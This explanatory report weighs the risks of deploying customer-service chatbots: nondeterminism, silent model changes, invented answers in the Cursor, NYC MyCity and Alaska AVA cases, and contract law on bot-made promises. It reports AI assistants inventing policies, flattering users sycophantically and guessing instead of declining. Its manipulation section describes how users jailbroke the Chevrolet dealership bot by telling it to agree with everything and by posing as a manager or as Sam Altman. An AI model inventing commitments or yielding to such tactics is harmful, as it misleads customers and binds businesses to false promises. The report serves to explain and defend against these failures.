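Identical requests often get different replies because of rounding, even at a temperature of 0, which should rule out chance. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

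A language model's probabilities result from a huge number of such sums. To save time, the provider's server processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds the numbers. A question sent on a quiet evening may therefore yield slightly different probabilities from the same question sent on a busy morning. This usually doesn't change the reply, but if the two most likely tokens are almost tied, rounding can determine which one is chosen. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the reply may then differ too.

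Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the varying replies to changes in batch size. Many engineers had blamed processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same hardware and got exactly the same result each time. When it changed the batch size, the result changed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) accepts this explanation. According to *The Unseen Variable*, the lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. With software that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same.

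That software is slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its version, compared with 61.5% for the lab's original. A vendor that runs its own model could accept the delay, but a clinic whose vendor rents a model from a large provider cannot require that provider to use the software.

Most of this variation is harmless to patients, because 80 differently worded replies may all state the same refund rule. It is a bigger problem for anyone who checks the assistant. If the clinic repeats a patient's question after a complaint and gets a correct answer, the patient may still have received a wrong one, so only a log of the original conversation can show what the patient was told. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that regression suites, the tests developers rerun after a change,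 rely on the false assumption that identical requests get identical output.

### Pinning, notice and repeated questions

Version pinning gives the deployer some control over when changes happen. Model providers typically offer pinned versions, but these fix only the model. The clinic also needs the vendor to freeze the system prompt, the temperature, the search method and the list of active features. Pinning the model would not have helped NEDA, because its bot originally had no generative model.

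| Change | Does a pinned model prevent it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor adds a feature, as with Tessa | No | A clause that requires consent |
| Vendor edits the system prompt or search method | No | Pinned settings, or notice of each edit |
| Provider updates the model behind a general name | Yes, if the provider keeps its word | Rerunning questions on a schedule |
| Provider changes its hardware or serving software | No | Rerunning questions on a schedule |
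| Provider retires the model | Only until the retirement date | Time to test the replacement |
| Server load varies | No | Slower software that gives repeatable replies |

Chauvin and colleagues note that users have no practical way to verify that a pinned version stays the same. Their own test partly addresses this problem, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. But the test needs direct access to the model and works only where the provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, 23% of the endpoints they could reach did so. The clinic cannot run the test from a chat window, but it can ask whether the vendor does. Pinning also means missing later improvements, including fixes for newly discovered ways of tricking the model.

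A change-notice clause requires the vendor to announce changes in advance. The Tessa dispute suggests that such a clause should describe what the bot may do, because a word like "upgrade" can mean almost any change. A clause saying "Tessa will send only replies that NEDA has approved" would have ruled out the new feature, whatever Cass called it.

A generative assistant has no approved list, so its clause has to name the model, the system prompt, the search method, and any new feature or source of information. It should also state how many days' notice the clinic gets, whether the clinic may refuse or postpone the change, and how soon after an urgent security fix the vendor must report it. Thirty days' notice would give the practice manager time to try the new version.

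The clause does not protect against a provider's silent changes, because the vendor cannot pass on a warning it never received. A small customer may also find it hard to negotiate such a clause, particularly if, like NEDA, it pays the vendor nothing. If the vendor's liability is capped, a breach may cost it little.

The clinic can detect some unannounced changes by choosing a fixed set of questions before launch and rerunning it on a schedule, as well as after every known change. Since the wording of replies varies, the manager should compare what each reply commits the clinic to, such as whether it offers a refund with less than 48 hours' notice. Each question needs several runs, both before and after a change. If the assistant gets a question wrong one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and ten runs have a 35% chance.

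The testing schedule determines how many patients encounter a fault before a check can catch it. At 1,500 conversations a month, an average of 750 take place between an unannounced change and the next check if checks are monthly, and about 170 if they are weekly.

An easier option for deployers of scripted bots is a simple program that compares every logged reply with the approved list, allowing for the blanks in templates, and raises an alarm at the first sentence not on it. At NEDA, such a check could have revealed the new feature the first time it answered a question, months before Maxwell did. To act on the alarm, the deployer ideally needs a right to return to the previous version or, failing that, a switch that turns the chatbot off without waiting for the vendor.

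## False answers to ordinary questions

Rerunning old questions shows whether an assistant has changed, but this helps only if its original answers were right. A generative assistant can give false answers from its first day, even to ordinary questions from customers who are not trying to trick it.

### How an honest question gets a false answer

The simplest case is a question that no document covers, such as the one that led the clinic's assistant to invent a bereavement refund. The system prompt includes an instruction to refer patients with such questions to reception, but this only makes a referral more likely.

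Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how often the tendency to answer wins. They gave ten small language models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones included passages that lacked the answer and multi-step questions with a necessary document missing. Before the first token of each reply, the researchers compared two of the model's scores:

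Δ = z_c − z_a

A model leans towards answering when the most likely token that would begin an answer scores at least as high as the most likely token that would begin an admission such as "I don't know". This happened on 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. In about 98% of cases, the model went on to do what the scores indicated.

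The researchers also traced which parts of each model affected Δ. Parts that favoured answering acted early in the computation, while parts that favoured declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. A small program trained on the activity of these parts was 12 percentage points more accurate than the model's own scores at judging whether to answer. The models therefore often answered questions despite containing usable signs that those questions were unanswerable. They had at most 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the model behind a typical commercial assistant, so the 27% may not apply to the clinic. But Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which frontier models also failed to decline reliably when the context lacked the answer.

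Retrieval can fail even when the answer is in the documents. Suppose the clinic's website has a current page that requires 48 hours' notice for a deposit refund and a forgotten PDF from three years ago that requires 24. Their vectors are nearly the same because they cover the same topic, and the vectors don't indicate which rule is in force. If the search returns only the PDF, the assistant accurately summarizes the outdated rule.

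Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, tested the search step of a customer service assistant they had built and deployed. For 309 customer questions, the correct entry was among the top 50 results 97% of the time but ranked first only 56% of the time. A model that receives only the first few results can therefore miss an entry that the search found. Replacing the assistant's language model, Qwen3.5-27B, with GPT-4o changed the accuracy of the final choice by less than one point. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026, but a stronger model would also have trouble if the results it received left out the correct entry.

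The model can also receive the right passage and misuse it. The search might return the deposit rule along with a page saying that patients can cancel flu vaccinations free of charge until the same morning. The assistant might then write, "You can cancel free of charge until the morning of your appointment." Every phrase has a source, so a quick look at the linked pages may not expose the mistake. The assistant might also turn an exception into a rule. If a news item on the website mentions that the clinic returned all deposits during a flood, the assistant may tell the bereaved patient that the clinic refunds deposits in emergencies.

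A model can contradict text that it has just received. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word has only one. Counting letters is unusually hard for software that processes text in larger pieces, so this result does not show how often a model misreads a refund policy.

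Finally, the customer's question can contain the error. A patient whose previous clinic refunded deposits after a bereavement might ask a clinic with no such rule, "Where do I send the death certificate to get my deposit back?" The assistant may reply with the email address in the clinic's documents, because an address fits the question better than a correction does.

*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 language models for a similar error with questions about 200 made-up species of microbe. The prompt explicitly allowed the answer "NA" for an unknown species, but the models treated the species as real in 34% of replies. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small Llama model. The full GPT-5, which is larger and more expensive than GPT-5 nano, did slightly worse at 2.5%, so a clinic cannot judge this risk from a model's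 size or price.

Training may strengthen the tendency to go along with a customer. Developers commonly adjust a model using people's ratings of its replies, and people prefer replies that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* warns that the resulting habit, called sycophancy, is most dangerous when the user needs criticism. The bereaved patient is in a similar position, because a useful reply would correct the assumption. Some customers exploit this habit, but it also misleads honest ones.

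### Why training favours a guess

The most influential explanation of invented answers comes from the same group of researchers, most of whom were at OpenAI when they did the work. They published it in 2025, then in revised form in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the first stage of training makes some false statements unavoidable, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward models for continuing to make them.

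In the first stage, called pretraining, a developer fits the model to a huge collection of text. The researchers assume that this text contains no errors, and show that the model will still produce some. Their proof turns the model into a classifier that sorts statements into valid and false ones, according to whether the model gives a statement more than a certain probability. They then show that

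err ≥ 2 × err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_c is the classifier's error rate on an even mixture of valid and false statements. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Pretraining also tends to make δ small. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore state many false ones.

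A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday that was missing from its training text. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of the share that never appear. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves, in a simplified setting, that a pretrained model's rate of false answers should be at least roughly this share. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should give false answers about at least roughly 20% of birthdays. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times.

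Like a person's birthday, the clinic's refund rule may have appeared only once in the training text, on the clinic's own website, or never, while the rules of other businesses appeared thousands of times. When retrieval fails to supply the clinic's rule, the model answers with what businesses usually say.

Later stages of training reduce such errors, but developers mostly judge their models by accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know", which scores zero. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) also criticizes four widely used tests of general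 knowledge, common sense, programming and arithmetic for giving no credit when a model declines to answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting L points for a wrong answer and stating this penalty in the question. Guessing then earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

p > L / (1 + L)

The clinic could work out its own L. Suppose a referral to reception costs $5 in staff time, a correct answer costs nothing, and a false promise costs the $50 deposit. Compared with a referral, a correct answer saves $5 and a false promise costs $45 more. L is therefore 45/5 = 9, and the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

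The researchers tried this on four frontier models from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Telling an assistant that errors will be penalized seems to make it more careful without making it good at judging its own answers. However, the models were answering obscure questions without any documents, and they should do better when given the right passage.

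The experiment also shows how accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look harmful. The researchers had each model answer a question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy under ordinary scoring, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. A clinic can give its vendor the same reason to reject it by paying for each conversation resolved without staff, since an invented answer may end a conversation as quickly as a correct one.

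*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) accepts the argument but notes that its evidence does not show whether a model invents an answer because it cannot retrieve the fact or because training rewarded guessing. The difference matters because better documents help with missing facts, but a habit of guessing has to be trained out of the model.

Some evidence suggests that models' habit of guessing contributes to false answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Models learn this habit from human ratings as well as test scores. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate replies during training often prefer confident,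 fluent answers to hesitant ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether invented answers are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid them for every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that they are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. The two positions are compatible because the proof counts any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". For the clinic, though, referring the question to reception is a good outcome.

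### Cursor's login policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a program that helps developers write code, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. Some wrote to customer support, where a chatbot that signed its reply "Sam" told one of them about a rule that did not exist. It said Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek.

Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the story spread quickly among developers and that some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a company cofounder, wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy." Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register, adds that the company refunded the developer who raised the issue and began labelling AI replies in its support email. The logouts came from a software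 fault that appeared on slow connections.

The company has not published the bot's instructions or the documents it used, so the cause of the reply is uncertain, but a gap in the documents seems most likely. The fault was new, so nobody could have written a help page about it yet. Customers wanted to know why they had been logged out, and a security rule is a common reason. A scripted bot with no reply for this problem would have had to apologize or pass the message to a person, and either way the company would have learned of the fault sooner.

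Customers also found the invented rule hard to doubt because it came from the company's own support address and matched what they had seen on their screens. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) observes that an invented policy looks real when it arrives through a company's own support channel.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in September 2023 as part of its MyCity online service. In early 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it and found that it misstated the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes several of the errors. The bot told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and suggested that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. It also told businesses they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

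The city kept the bot online, Offenhartz reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024). Officials changed the notice beside it to call the bot "a beta product" and tell users, "Do not use its responses as legal or professional advice" (THE CITY, 2024). The warning is awkward because the city had built the bot to explain its rules to businesses. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, had said "That can't happen to government" when he spoke on a panel about the Air Canada chatbot and its false bereavement policy (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active*, 2024).

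The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions that the bot would accept, but this left some legitimate questions unanswered. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) reports that the bot did not answer 23 of 48 questions that it should have answered, including the mayor's name and how to apply for childcare. When auditors asked about business trash disposal, the bot replied that it had no information because its knowledge was limited to city government topics. When they asked the same question again, it gave a detailed answer. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result.

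The city's technology office told the auditors that the bot was over 95% accurate and that negative feedback was about 2.25% of all responses. The auditors found that the office had divided by the number of questions it had recorded, not the larger number users had asked. With the larger number, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%.

The auditors reported that 71% of feedback was negative. This figure and the city's 2.25% probably describe mostly the same complaints. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 replies, 50 of them negatively. Those 50 are 71% of the 70 ratings and about 2.3% of 2,200 questions. Neither percentage is an error rate, because most users rate nothing, and a business owner who receives a confident false answer has no reason to complain.

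In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. By February 4 the city had taken it down and stated on its web page that the "beta test has ended".

### Alaska's assistant for probate questions

Alaska's court system spent longer preparing its chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), which answers questions about probate, the legal process of passing on a dead person's property. LawDroid, a small legal technology company, built AVA to draw on the court's web pages. The team expected the work to take three months, but a consultant on the project said in NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), published on January 3, that it had already taken well over a year and three months.

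False answers were one of the main difficulties. The assistant sometimes gave information that wasn't in the court's documents, and this happened with every model the team tried. When testers asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, but Alaska has no law school. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, said, "we need to be 100% accurate, and that's really difficult with this technology."

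The team wrote 91 test questions, such as which form transfers a dead relative's car. *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026) explains that team members asked AVA each question, recorded the reply and judged its accuracy and clarity, and LawDroid then made corrections. This took too long to repeat in full, so the team reduced the list to 16 questions, or 15 according to the podcast. The shorter list included questions that AVA had got wrong, complicated questions and questions that many people were likely to ask.

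LawDroid's founder, Tom Martin, said that 20 questions cost about 11 cents under one setup. At that rate, all 91 would cost about 50 cents. Testing was expensive because it required people who knew probate law well enough to judge the replies. A small clinic would also need someone like the practice manager to judge whether an answer about deposits is right.

Early versions also offered condolences, but the team removed most of them after testers said they were tired of hearing that people were sorry for their loss. The clinic could be wrong to assume that its bereaved patient wants sympathy from a chatbot.

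The court launched AVA in January 2026 with a narrower purpose than it had planned. Marz had wanted AVA to do what the court's human helpers do, but was no longer confident that a chatbot could. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page warns that AVA may make mistakes and asks users to check its answers against the linked court pages. The court keeps transcripts and may have outside organizations audit them. These steps give the user and the court a chance to notice a false answer, but do not prevent one. Links help least when an answer links to the right page but misstates it, because the user then has to read the page closely to notice the error.

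### How often assistants with documents are wrong

Most published error rates come from artificial tests, but Wu and colleagues also reviewed real conversations. Their older system searched a list of frequently asked questions and had a language model write an answer from the results. It handled 79.0% of the reviewed conversations correctly. In the newer system, the model selects an entry from the list, asks a clarifying question or starts a handover, while program code enforces limits such as how often it may ask. This system handled 89.5% of conversations correctly.

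At the clinic's 1,500 conversations a month, these rates would mean about 315 unsatisfactory conversations with the older design and 157 with the newer one. Not all of them would contain false statements, since a wrong action, such as an unnecessary handover, may also count as a failure. The team also graded its own product. The improvement is still notable because the newer design partly returns to the logic of a scripted bot.

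The team's other tests suggest that both searching and reading cause errors. On 200 separate conversations, a better ranking of search results raised accuracy from 86.5% to 88.5%. With the original ranking, extra training for the model that makes the final choice raised accuracy from 86.5% to 90.5%. The gains are about four and eight conversations, so much of the difference between them could be chance. The second gain came without better search results, which means the original model had been misusing some of the entries it received.

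An assistant can describe a policy correctly and still break it. The best-known test of whether assistants follow policy is τ-bench, which the company Sierra published in 2024. One language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. The model being tested receives a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing bookings or orders. The customer might ask for a ticket change that the policy forbids. At the end, a program checks that the company's database is in the correct state and that the replies contained any facts the customer needed.

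OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks and was even less reliable when it had to repeat them. Scores have risen a lot since then. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 86% of the retail tasks and 70% of the airline tasks on τ²-bench, a successor to the original test. Models released in 2026 probably do better. The airline part has only 50 tasks, so a two-point difference between models can reflect the result for a single simulated customer.

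Even an assistant with a perfect score could give the clinic's patients false answers, because the test mainly checks what happened to the records. Suppose the assistant tells the bereaved patient, "You will receive your $50 within 30 days", and then leaves the deposit alone, as the policy requires. The assistant can pass because the database is correct, even though the patient now has a written promise of a refund. The test also gives the model each simulated company's full policy in a single, current document, so it doesn't check what happens when the model finds a forgotten PDF. To learn how its own assistant handles late cancellations, the clinic has to ask it about them and read the replies.

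## Customers who talk the assistant into a promise

A few customers want the assistant to promise them something specific, such as a refund or a lower price, and keep writing until it does.

### Why a customer's words can override the deployer's

The model receives the system prompt and the customer's messages as one block of text. Model providers insert markers to show where the customer's words begin, and train their models to follow the system prompt when the two conflict. But the markers are only more tokens, and the training only makes the model likely to follow the system prompt. No separate mechanism stops a customer's message from changing how the model treats the system prompt.

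Ordinary software keeps what a customer types separate from the terms a business sets. A patient can type "the deposit is $0" into the comments box of a booking form, and the clinic's system will still charge $50, because it reads the amount from a different field. A scripted bot gives similar protection because it can only send replies from a fixed set.

The vendor can't tell the model to ignore all instructions from customers, because honest customers constantly give them, such as "Please answer in Spanish" or "Just give me the phone number". The model has to distinguish acceptable requests from unacceptable ones by their meaning, and people can disguise an unacceptable request as an acceptable one. For example, someone might claim to be the practice manager and announce a new refund rule in the same words the real manager might have used in the system prompt. Developers call deliberate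 attempts to manipulate the model this way prompt injection.

Persistence also helps the customer, because the block of text includes the assistant's own earlier replies. Once a shop's assistant has offered 10% off, the text describes a shop that gives discounts, and agreeing to 20% fits that text better than it did before.

### Chevrolet of Watsonville

In December 2023 the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, had a chatbot from Fullpath, which sells marketing software to dealers. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the site when he noticed that the chat window was "powered by ChatGPT". He asked the bot for Python code to find out how general it was, and it wrote the code. His screenshots spread from Mastodon to X, and other people joined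 in.

Chris Bakke told a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree with everything the customer said, supplied the wording of its answer, and offered $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe SUV. Landymore's *Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys for $1* quotes the reply: "That's a deal, and that's a legally binding offer — no takesies backsies." The Decoder reports that Colin Fraser posed as a manager of the dealership, told the bot what deal to offer, and got the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax down from $18,633 to $17,300, with extras that included a weekend at a luxury resort. The bot also described a rival's truck, the Ford F-150, as capable, according to The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1*.

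According to The Decoder, a user got past the first fix, a new guardrail, by posing as Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Fullpath shut down the bot on that dealer's site. No sale followed, and no court ruled on the promise. Business Insider and Landymore both say the promise was not legally binding, but neither gives a reason.

Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, argued that the bot had done well. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Horwitz (2023) counts 3,000 attempts to make it say silly things, 99% of which failed, and hundreds of attempts to hack it, all of which failed. Business Insider's reporter read some of the logs and confirmed that the bot often refused. But in a press statement that appears in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, Fullpath claimed to have stopped all of more than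 3,000 attempts. Given the screenshots, the 99% figure is easier to believe, and it means about 30 attempts succeeded.

A 99% refusal rate is weak protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, in 100 attempts and 95% in 300. Real attempts are not independent because people copy what worked for others, which improves their chances further.

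Horwitz also wrote that "Real shoppers don't do this stuff." That is probably true of asking for Python code and $1 cars, but real shoppers do haggle. Fraser's price was only 7% below the original. A salesperson might well have agreed to it, so a dealer who saw it in a log might not have noticed anything wrong.

Another dealer's Fullpath bot refused when The Autopian asked it for a new Blazer EV at $1. By then Fullpath had released an update that identified and banned pranksters, so the refusal is weak evidence of how the other bots would have behaved that weekend.

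### An 80% discount code

A British case from February 2026 rests on a single anonymous Reddit post, which Hinojosa summarizes in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, and nobody seems to have confirmed it. A customer of a small business reportedly spent an hour persuading its assistant to create a discount and then to raise it repeatedly. When the discount reached 80%, the assistant produced a coupon code. The business had never given it the power to issue discounts, and the checkout rejected the code. The customer then paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and typed the code into the order comments. The owner cancelled the order, refunded the deposit and explained that the code was invalid.

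If £8,000 was the full price, the discount was worth £6,400, which could be a serious loss for a small shop. Luckily, the checkout compared the code with a list outside the chat.

The parcel company DPD had a less expensive problem in January 2024, when its chatbot swore and, as Fortune (2024) reports, insulted the company. This embarrassed DPD, but the chatbot had made no promise that a customer could ask the company to honor.

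### Was there an offer?

Whether a business must honour a chatbot's promise depends on local law, but courts in the United States, England, most of Canada and Singapore ask similar questions because they share the common law tradition. A contract starts with an offer, a statement of definite terms that the other side can turn into a contract by accepting. Adverts and price labels usually only invite customers to make an offer, which the business may decline. A chatbot's reply to one person about one product is closer to a real offer.

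Courts consider how a reasonable person would have understood the words. In Leonard v. Pepsico (1999), a man tried to claim a fighter jet that a Pepsi commercial had jokingly listed as a prize for 7 million points. He sent a cheque for about $700,000 to buy the points for a jet that cost around $23 million. A federal court in New York held that no reasonable person could have taken the commercial for an offer of a jet. Bakke's $1 Tahoe would probably fail for the same reason, even though the bot called the deal legally binding, because Bakke had supplied that phrase and it was no evidence of what the dealership meant.

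Conversations are harder to judge when the customer is serious. In June 2026 The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* retold a CBC report about Zack Giacomelli, who wanted to sell his 2021 BMW back to the BMW Toronto dealership. He texted with "Quinn", which offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his car loan. Giacomelli asked for C$28,000, and Quinn answered that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested he come in at 3:30 that day. Moments later a sales consultant called to say that Quinn was a chatbot and had made the offer in error.

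The dealership valued the car at closer to C$20,000. Its sales manager said the bot had mistaken the loan balance for the price the dealer should pay, according to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026). After CBC contacted the dealership, it honoured the original figure.

Giacomelli did nothing wrong, but a court might not have found a contract. At common law, a business can usually withdraw an offer until the customer accepts it, and a counteroffer ends the original offer. By asking for C$28,000, he may have given up the C$27,162.79. "Sounds reasonable" could be an acceptance of the new price or just encouragement before the meeting. Online shops have a similar defence, because their terms often state that the customer's order is the offer and that the shop accepts it only by confirming or dispatching. The British owner may therefore have been free to turn the order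 down.

### No human agreed to it

Laws written long before generative assistants existed allow a program to form a contract for a business even if no employee agreed to the deal. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, provides that a person and an "electronic agent" can form a contract even if nobody reviews what the program does. Its definition of an electronic agent covers any program that responds to messages without human review, which seems broad enough to include a chatbot. A 2005 United Nations convention has a similar rule for international contracts between businesses.

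These laws remove only one objection. E-SIGN, the US federal act on electronic signatures, protects a contract made through an electronic agent only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Uniform Act lets a customer undo a typing error if the program gave no chance to correct it, but it has no matching rule for a business whose program makes the error. That business has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

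### Did the business appear to authorize the bot?

Under agency law, which determines when one party can bind another, a representative has actual authority to do what the business has permitted, and apparent authority to do what the business has led customers to believe is permitted. The British shop's assistant had no actual authority to grant discounts. Hinojosa argues that a chatbot with the company's branding and an official customer service role can still have apparent authority, because a reasonable customer has no cause to check its statements.

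Apparent authority must come from the business's conduct, so a bot cannot create it by claiming to have it. Putting an assistant on the website to answer questions probably suggests that it can state prices and current offers. It does not obviously suggest that the assistant can negotiate, any more than a receptionist can. That may change as customers get used to bargaining with software. Fortune describes a shop chatbot built for haggling, whose users went online to compare who got the best discount. A customer who has met such a bot could reasonably think another shop's works the same way. A notice beside the chat window saying that staff must confirm every discount would weaken that customer's argument considerably.

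Software also may not qualify as a legal agent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a similar view in January 2026. A chatbot had promised a user ¥100,000 if its information was wrong. City News Service reports that the chatbot also advised him to sue in that court, which he did, for ¥9,999. The court dismissed the claim, ruling that AI cannot make a legally recognized expression of intent and that the chatbot's output did not express the provider's intent either.

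The ruling may not help a shop much, even in China. The user sued the chatbot's developer over the chatbot's promise to pay for its own errors, and hardly any business makes such a promise. A shop's assistant that quotes a price for the shop's goods is doing what the shop put it there to do, or something close to it. And if the assistant is a tool, the shop may be bound directly, without the assistant needing authority to act as its agent. English judges have long held that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by setting it up to take money.

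### Did the customer know it was a mistake?

A business that meets all these conditions may still escape a promise made by mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) sets out the rules in Quoine v B2C2, a dispute about automated cryptocurrency trades. If one side is mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side actually knows this, there is no contract. The court may infer this knowledge from the circumstances, and someone who deliberately ignores an obvious mistake counts as knowing. If the other side should have known but didn't, the mistaken party can still ask the court to set the contract aside, but must show sharp practice. The court then weighs the mistaken party's carelessness, which could count against a shop that never read its assistant's conversations.

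An earlier Singapore case shows how the first rule works. A website listed laser printers at S$66 instead of S$3,854, and six people ordered more than 1,600 of them. The courts concluded that the buyers knew about the error and refused to enforce the orders.

English law makes it harder for the business to get out of the contract. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, a mistake by one side typically does not void a contract unless the other side knew of it. The Singapore court says English judges seem, on balance, to reject the second route.

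California law is more favorable to the business. In Donovan v. RRL Corp. (2001), a newspaper had printed a dealer's price for a used Jaguar as $25,995 instead of $37,995. The buyer did not know about the error, and the state's Supreme Court agreed that there was a contract. But it let the dealer cancel, because the mistake was made in good faith and enforcing the price would have been unconscionable. A California dealer whose chatbot took a third off the price of a car could make the same argument, even against an honest customer. The buyer could reply that this mistake, unlike a newspaper's misprint, resulted from the dealer's choice to let an unreliable assistant deal with customers.

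### What Quoine v B2C2 adds

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which the trading firm B2C2 sold using its own software. In April 2017, after Quoine had failed to update some of its systems, the exchange ran short of orders. Quoine's software then bought ether for two customers at B2C2's price of about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won.

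Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they took place, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. It chose the programmer's, from when the software was written until the contract was made. The court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone mistaken would accept such a price, and meant to take advantage of the mistake. B2C2's programmer had set the price mainly to protect the company if something unexpected happened. One judge, Lord Mance, dissented and would have allowed the reversal because any reasonable trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

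In most chatbot disputes, a court would not need to examine what a programmer knew. The business claims the mistake, and the person who may have known about it is the customer, who read the reply and typed the next message. The transcript is good evidence of what the customer was thinking. The programmer's knowledge would matter if the customer had used an AI agent to negotiate, and a court might then examine whether the person who set it up meant it to exploit other people's faulty assistants. However, the judgment concerns deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, and its reasoning may not apply to generative assistants.

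Another part of the judgment could be worse for businesses. The court held that the two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but were not mistaken about the price. The software on both sides had done what it was programmed to do. At common law, a mistaken assumption of this kind does not undo a contract, even if the other side knows about it. A customer could argue that a shop whose assistant gives away 80% made the same error when it let software talk to customers and assumed that the software would work properly.

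The comparison with Quoine is imperfect because the judges in that case stressed that the trades had stayed within limits the programmers had set, while the British shop had set no discount for its assistant to offer. An invented discount seems closer to the case of the S$66 printer, in which the website showed a price the seller had never chosen. Until a court decides the point, a business should not count on the printer comparison.

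### The joker, the haggler and the honest customer

Suppose a customer asks a furniture shop's assistant whether a £400 table can arrive by Saturday. The assistant says it can, and adds that new customers get 15% back after their first purchase. The customer had not asked for a discount. She buys the table and then writes to claim her £60, but the shop has no such offer.

| | Joker: Tahoe for $1 | Haggler: 80% off | Honest customer: 15% unasked |
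|---|---|---|---|
| Did the words look like a serious offer? | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Was it reasonable to think the bot could make it? | No | Doubtful | Yes, unless a notice ruled it out |
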